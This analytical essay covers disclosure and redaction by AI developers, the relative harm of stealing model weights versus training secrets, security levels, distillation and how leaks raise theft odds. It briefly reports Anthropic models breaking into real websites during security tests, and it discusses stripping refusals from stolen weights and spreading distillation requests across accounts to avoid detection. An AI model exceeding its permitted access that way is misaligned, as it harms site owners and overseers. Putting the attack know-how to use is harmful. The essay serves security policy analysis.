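Besides warning defenders, publishing lets outsiders hold a company to account for things they would not otherwise know about. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a demand for information about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real websites during security tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. One question was whether the company could now affirm that there had been no others.

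Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, so it scanned a broader selection of about 481 million and found the same four incidents. This is good evidence for outside review, because Anthropic discovered the mistake while preparing material for the reviewer.

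The letter also shows why some restraint is reasonable. Casar's office wanted the instructions given to the models and the reasoning they had produced. This material could help Congress judge whether Anthropic had been careless, but a detailed record of how a model broke into a website could also help someone repeat the attack. Anthropic can publish a withheld record at any time, but it cannot take back a published one that turns out to be dangerous.

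Much of this conflict disappears if a trusted outsider reads the full text and the public gets their verdict. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this a great way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. The approach worked fairly well for the five passages METR checked. But nobody outside Anthropic is known to have reviewed the August report this way. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review but had not done so when the report appeared.

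Having a trusted reader check the redacted passages is also the best answer to the suspicion that companies redact to avoid embarrassment. "Public safety" and "confidential business information" are broad labels, and a reader who cannot see the passage cannot tell whether the label was applied honestly. In Anthropic's case the evidence is mixed. METR found no redaction that merely hid something embarrassing, and Anthropic disclosed the failure of its filters when it could probably have kept quiet. But it also removed the entire account of an incident that its own model had assessed as important.

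A company's embarrassing disclosures are weak evidence about what it has left out. thezvi considered the August report moderately good news, but only if Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A silent omission leaves no mark for a reviewer to question, so METR's method would not detect it.

Reviewers could check whether a developer's full report leaves out incidents without saying so by sampling the developer's internal records. If a developer logged several hundred safety incidents in six months, a reviewer could choose 30 at random and check whether the report covers each one, either individually or in a total. If one in ten logged incidents were missing from the report, the chance that all 30 would pass is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Finding no omissions would be fairly strong evidence that the developer had left out less than a tenth of what it logged. The reviewer would need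 access to the complete log, and the developer would have to record incidents honestly.

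## Comparison with stolen model weights

Anthropic reported that the outsiders who got into its systems in April and October 2026 did not reach its model weights. This is only partly reassuring, because some thieves would find other information more valuable than weights, and such information can also help a thief reach the weights later.

### What each theft gives the thief

Non-weight information is too varied to compare with weights as a single category, so the table separates claims about a model's existence and abilities, operational details such as server names and schedules, and algorithmic insights.

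| | Weights | Existence and capability claims | Operational details | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate use | Running the model | Choosing a target | Planning a break-in or a deception | Usually none until the thief trains or adapts a model |
| Resources still needed | Chips to run it and some engineering | A way to get the model or build a similar one | A credential and skill at intrusion | Chips, data and engineers |
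| Developer's safeguards | Lost | Unaffected | Still in place unless a break-in succeeds | Absent from any model the thief builds |
| Ease of copying | Hard: terabytes | Very easy: a sentence | Easy: a few pages | Often easy, but some fill tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Chance of detection | Fair, if the developer monitors its network | High if published, low if overheard | Low until someone uses them | Low, especially in conversation |
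| Shelf life | Months at the frontier, longer for doing harm | Until the official announcement | Until the developer changes them | Weeks to years |
| Repair | None | None | Often possible, by changing servers, passwords or dates | None, except finding something better |

The entries on detection are the least certain, because nobody can count the thefts that went unnoticed.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to a thief who has computing power, data and engineers. But the thief can apply an insight to one model after another, which gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". They therefore consider some insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

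Those resources are expensive even for DeepSeek, a company known for its efficiency. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the basis of its R1 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

Stealing weights also frees the thief from the developer's safeguards. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the director of the RAND centre that studied weight theft, explains that the developer cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computers, and that the thief can train it further to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. For example, according to ai.rud.is, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, so someone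 who stole the safer product's weights would also have the more dangerous one.

The main protection for model weights is their size. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that a thief would have to copy about 2 terabytes to steal a frontier model, but only 1 kilobyte, roughly a paragraph of text, to steal a useful share of a month's algorithmic secrets. It gives the ratio between the two as about a million, but these figures imply two billion.

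To copy 2 terabytes in two months, a thief would need to average almost 400 kilobytes a second. A developer might notice that much traffic, and could also limit how fast data can leave its servers. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying the weights would take more than six years, while copying the paragraph would take a tenth of a second. Such a limit is hard to impose on servers that also answer customers, because the answers have to leave the servers too.

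Employees can also use weights without being able to copy them. RAND (2024) noted that most work with a model does not require permission to read the whole weight file, so a company can require staff to access the weights through software that resists copying. A researcher, however, cannot improve a training method without knowing what it is.

A developer cannot get stolen weights back. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had leaked permanently. It cited reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A developer will eventually produce a better model, but Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this matters mainly for economic competition. If someone can use the stolen model to do something terrible, the company having a better one a few months later does not help much.

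### A criminal group, a rival company and a state

A criminal group would find stolen weights easier to use than a new method for training frontier models. Holding a 2-terabyte model in memory would take at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, but the group could rent those. It could also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. It could do little with the training method except sell it.

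But criminals can already do a lot without stealing a model. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic argued that AI's ability to speed up every stage of an attack is a greater risk than its ability to write exploits. A paid account or an open-weight model can help with many of those stages. Stealing weights would also let criminals avoid monitoring and perhaps use a stronger model. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a criminal would gain little by stealing Mythos, and if GLM is a few months behind, the theft would give the criminal roughly that much of a lead.

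A rival AI company would probably prefer the training method to the weights, since it already has chips and engineers. Selling access to a stolen model would be risky because the original developer could compare the two models' answers and sue. A stolen method is easier to hide, and the rival can claim to have discovered it independently, as companies often do. The weights would still be useful inside the company for research and for training its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

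A state could use both stolen weights and stolen methods. Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude Code because the hackers were using its service. It could not have detected them this way if they had been running a stolen copy of the model. A state could also pass stolen methods to its own AI companies.

News of a rival's progress can affect a state's decisions even if it helps no one build or steal a model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a situation in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This requires security strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt and question whether the threats would keep the peace. Still,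 if they are right about the conditions, complete secrecy about capabilities would undermine this arrangement, which a company thinking only about theft would miss.

### How long a stolen model or method helps

The following example is a simplification. Suppose that better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, the historical rate RAND cites. If a model needs an amount C₀ today, then after t months it needs

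C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

A method that makes training f times as efficient is therefore worth

8 × log₂(f) months

of algorithmic progress. For a method that doubles efficiency, f is 2 and the answer is eight months. For the invented training secret in the discussion of RAND's experts, which cut costs by 30%, f is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the answer is about four months. To someone who cannot train models, either method is worth nothing unless they can sell it.

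Suppose a rival company is 12 months behind the leader. Both have a fixed amount of computing power and improve their algorithms at the same rate. The rival steals either the leader's best model or a method that doubles efficiency. Training a model with the method would take the rival four months.

| Months since the theft | Months behind with the stolen model | Months behind with the stolen method |
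|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 |

The stolen model is more useful to the rival than the method for the first four months, but less useful after that. By the twelfth month, the rival's own models would have caught up with the stolen one anyway. A criminal group that cannot train models would keep falling behind unless it found a newer model to download.

The result changes if developers also buy more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have made that computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, doubling it about every three months. At that rate, a method that doubles efficiency brings the rival only about three months closer to the leader,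 to nine months behind. The stolen model would be more valuable than the method for the first nine months instead of the first four.

The method is worth even less if the rival already knows part of it or would soon have discovered it, but worth more if it also makes other improvements possible.

The value of a stolen model also depends on what the thief wants it to do. thezvi estimates that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A thief who wanted to automate AI research would probably value Model 2 more than the index suggests.

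### RAND's study of weight security

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, and later based its list of ways to steal insights on them. Experts then estimated how likely each method was to succeed in a single operation by each class of attacker against an average technology company.

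Many of these methods are cheap. For $180, an attacker can buy a USB cable that gives them remote control of any computer someone plugs it into. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups but feasible for states, so a company that wants to stop states needs extra defences. The experts agreed more about what weaker attackers could do than about what the strongest could do.

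The report also sets out the five weight security levels. At WSL1, a company limits access to the weights and encrypts them as well as it can. At WSL2, it keeps them only on servers and logs every sensitive use.

WSL3 has to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. Fewer people have access, they work through software designed to prevent copying, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris why the number of people matters. If 50 employees can copy the weights and the company is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%. This assumes that each employee's loyalty is independent of the others'. Nevo also doubted that any chief executive could be 98% sure of 50 people.

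At WSL4, the company moves the weights to isolated storage with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Where available, it also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. Security professionals polled for Dean's forecast mostly expected WSL5, the top level, to need government help and more than six months of work.

### What developers protect against now

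Anthropic protects the weights of its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In May 2025 it narrowed the range of threats the standard covers by changing a footnote. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state has compromised.

Anthropic repeated these limits in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to ai.rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that can combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

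Anthropic's admission is strong evidence about its own defences, since it had little to gain from making it. It is weaker evidence about other companies, whose defences Anthropic cannot inspect. On RAND's scale, Anthropic's standard falls somewhat short of WSL3, which also requires defences against a senior researcher who decides to steal the weights.

The August report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on outgoing traffic, approval by two people, hardware security keys and a list of permitted programs. Administrators of Anthropic's cloud systems must also log in again every hour. Anthropic attached reservations to six of the ten controls, but redacted them and did not reveal which six they concerned. Outsiders can see that the protections have gaps but not where they are.

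Anthropic expects protecting model weights from theft to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining from better AI faster than defenders are. It also expects that closing off other ways to copy a model, such as distillation, will make stealing the weights more attractive.

Completely isolating the weights from outside networks would help, but it is difficult for a company that sells access to its models. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to start running models in isolated environments soon. It had not put comparable effort into the prototypes' physical security. Its main target is now to complete "a strong majority" of a list of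 security improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version of the roadmap omits details that would help attackers.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional American AI company and its Chinese rival. Dean's accompanying forecast estimated how well each side would protect its weights and its algorithmic secrets. Dean counted a company as reaching a security level only if it had a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by attackers of the same level.

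The forecast depends heavily on how many employees are spies or have been coerced. Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets at the end of 2024, and that about 0.5% of them, or five people, were leaking to the other side. This was roughly the proportion of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. In the forecast, about 2,000 people have access by 2026, and 1% of them, or 20 people, are leaking.

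Dean therefore expected companies to protect their secrets much less well than their weights. In 2025, a fairly unskilled thief might have stolen the secrets by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027. The US government then helps the company reach WSL5 by the end of that year. The secrets do not get equivalent protection until 2028, after the company has limited access to about 100 people.

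| Forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading US companies reach WSL3 in 2026 | Anthropic's standard covers outside criminals but not sophisticated insiders |
| An operation costing $1 million can still steal secrets in 2026 | Outside researchers reached Anthropic's internal messages in October, but not its source code |
| China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | US agencies accused six separate Chinese companies of distillation in September |
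| About 1% of US staff with broad access leak secrets in 2026 | No public figures exist |
| China steals a frontier model's weights in early 2027 | The date has not arrived, and nobody has publicly documented such a theft |

Dean seems to have been about right, or slightly too optimistic, about how well companies would protect their weights, at least for Anthropic. The October break-in fits the forecast for secrets, although the researchers did not set out to steal training methods. The forecast of a merger looks premature.

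The lack of any publicly known theft is only weak evidence that states have not already stolen weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of never became public. But the share of employees who are informants is still the weakest part of the forecast. The Manhattan Project was a single wartime programme, and several of its spies sympathised with the Soviet Union, so a present-day AI company may have many fewer spies, or more.

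### Distillation

The forecast barely covers distillation, which gives a rival some of a model's abilities without its weights or the developer's secrets. The rival sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only access to the stronger model, a reasonably capable model to train and some computing power.

Access can be fairly cheap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report defined a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a real improvement in areas such as programming, hacking or biology. If each transcript contained 20,000 tokens of output, the output for 10,000 transcripts would cost $8,000 at Claude Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens. The rival would also pay for input tokens, and might need to spread its requests over many accounts to avoid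 detection.

A distilled model learns mainly from the answers the rival collected, so it is not a copy of the original and may lack skills that the rival's questions never tested. An outsider also cannot distil a model that is available only inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, without first gaining access to it, so keeping a model internal protects it from distillation better than any filter.

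Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts, with and without the rewriting that hides Claude's working notes. According to ai.rud.is, the rewriting clearly reduced how much the models improved at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time the report covered, Anthropic applied these defences only to Fable 5, and a bug had weakened part of them for a few days after Fable 5 launched.

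On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models ("US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...", The Next Web, September 2026). According to "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (Reuters, November 2026), Chinese officials had already responded to similar accusations in talks in July 2026, defending distillation as a standard technique.

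Distillation is a standard technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, so the dispute is largely about permission.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Settling the question would require training comparable models with and without the American outputs. The closest public evidence is DeepSeek's experiment with an Alibaba model that was released before OpenAI's o1. The experiment suggests that Chinese companies can make large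 gains with their own methods.

Non-weight information can make distillation easier, as the Claude Code leak did by revealing Anthropic's fake tools. But someone with an account and their own capable model can do a lot of distillation without leaked information.

### From information to weights

Information that has little value on its own can still help someone steal weights. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of malicious software on a mobile phone that records the sound of someone typing on a nearby computer and uses it to work out their password. A spy would first need to know whose password to steal and where that person works, which leaked staff lists, schedules and internal messages could reveal.

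The thief would then have to get into the company's network, find the weights, get permission to read them and copy them out without being stopped. The chance of success is

P(theft) = P(gets in) × P(finds the weights) × P(can read them) × P(copies them out),

where each step assumes that the thief has completed the one before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 50%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance of theft is then 0.3%. A leak of staff lists and server names raises the first two to 80% and 50%, which raises the chance of theft to 0.8%. If the theft would cost the developer and the public $10 billion, the leak adds $50 million to the expected harm, even though it contains no weights.

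Now suppose the developer requires two people to approve access and strictly limits outgoing traffic, which cuts the last two chances to 5% and 2%. The leak then raises the chance of theft from 0.015% to 0.04%. That still makes theft about 2.7 times as likely, but it adds only $2.5 million to the expected harm. Strong controls on the later steps therefore make most leaks about the earlier steps much less important.

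Several of Anthropic's ten controls work this way. Someone who has overheard a password still needs the employee's hardware key and an approved device. Hourly logins limit how long a stolen session is useful. An attacker with a working session still needs a second person's approval to reach the weights, and must then move terabytes of data through a restricted connection.

The known incidents are consistent with this. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026, the researchers who read Anthropic's internal messages that October, and the hacker who got into OpenAI's forum in 2023 did not reach any weights. But none of them is known to have tried, so these cases do not show that the controls would have stopped a determined thief.

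A state can get around many of these controls, for example by recruiting both of the people who approve access or by attacking a supplier whose software already runs inside the network. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers believed to be working for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used program. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further attack. They had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them. A leaked list of an AI company's suppliers could be more useful to such an attacker than a leaked password.

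Leaks about the controls are also more dangerous than leaks about names and places, because they can help an attacker with the steps where the developer has its best chance of stopping a theft. In the example with strong controls, learning of a server that the traffic limit did not cover might raise an attacker's chance of copying the weights out from 2% to 50%, which would make theft 25 times as likely. Anthropic therefore had good reason to redact its reservations about six of the ten controls, even though the redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge how well it protects its weights.
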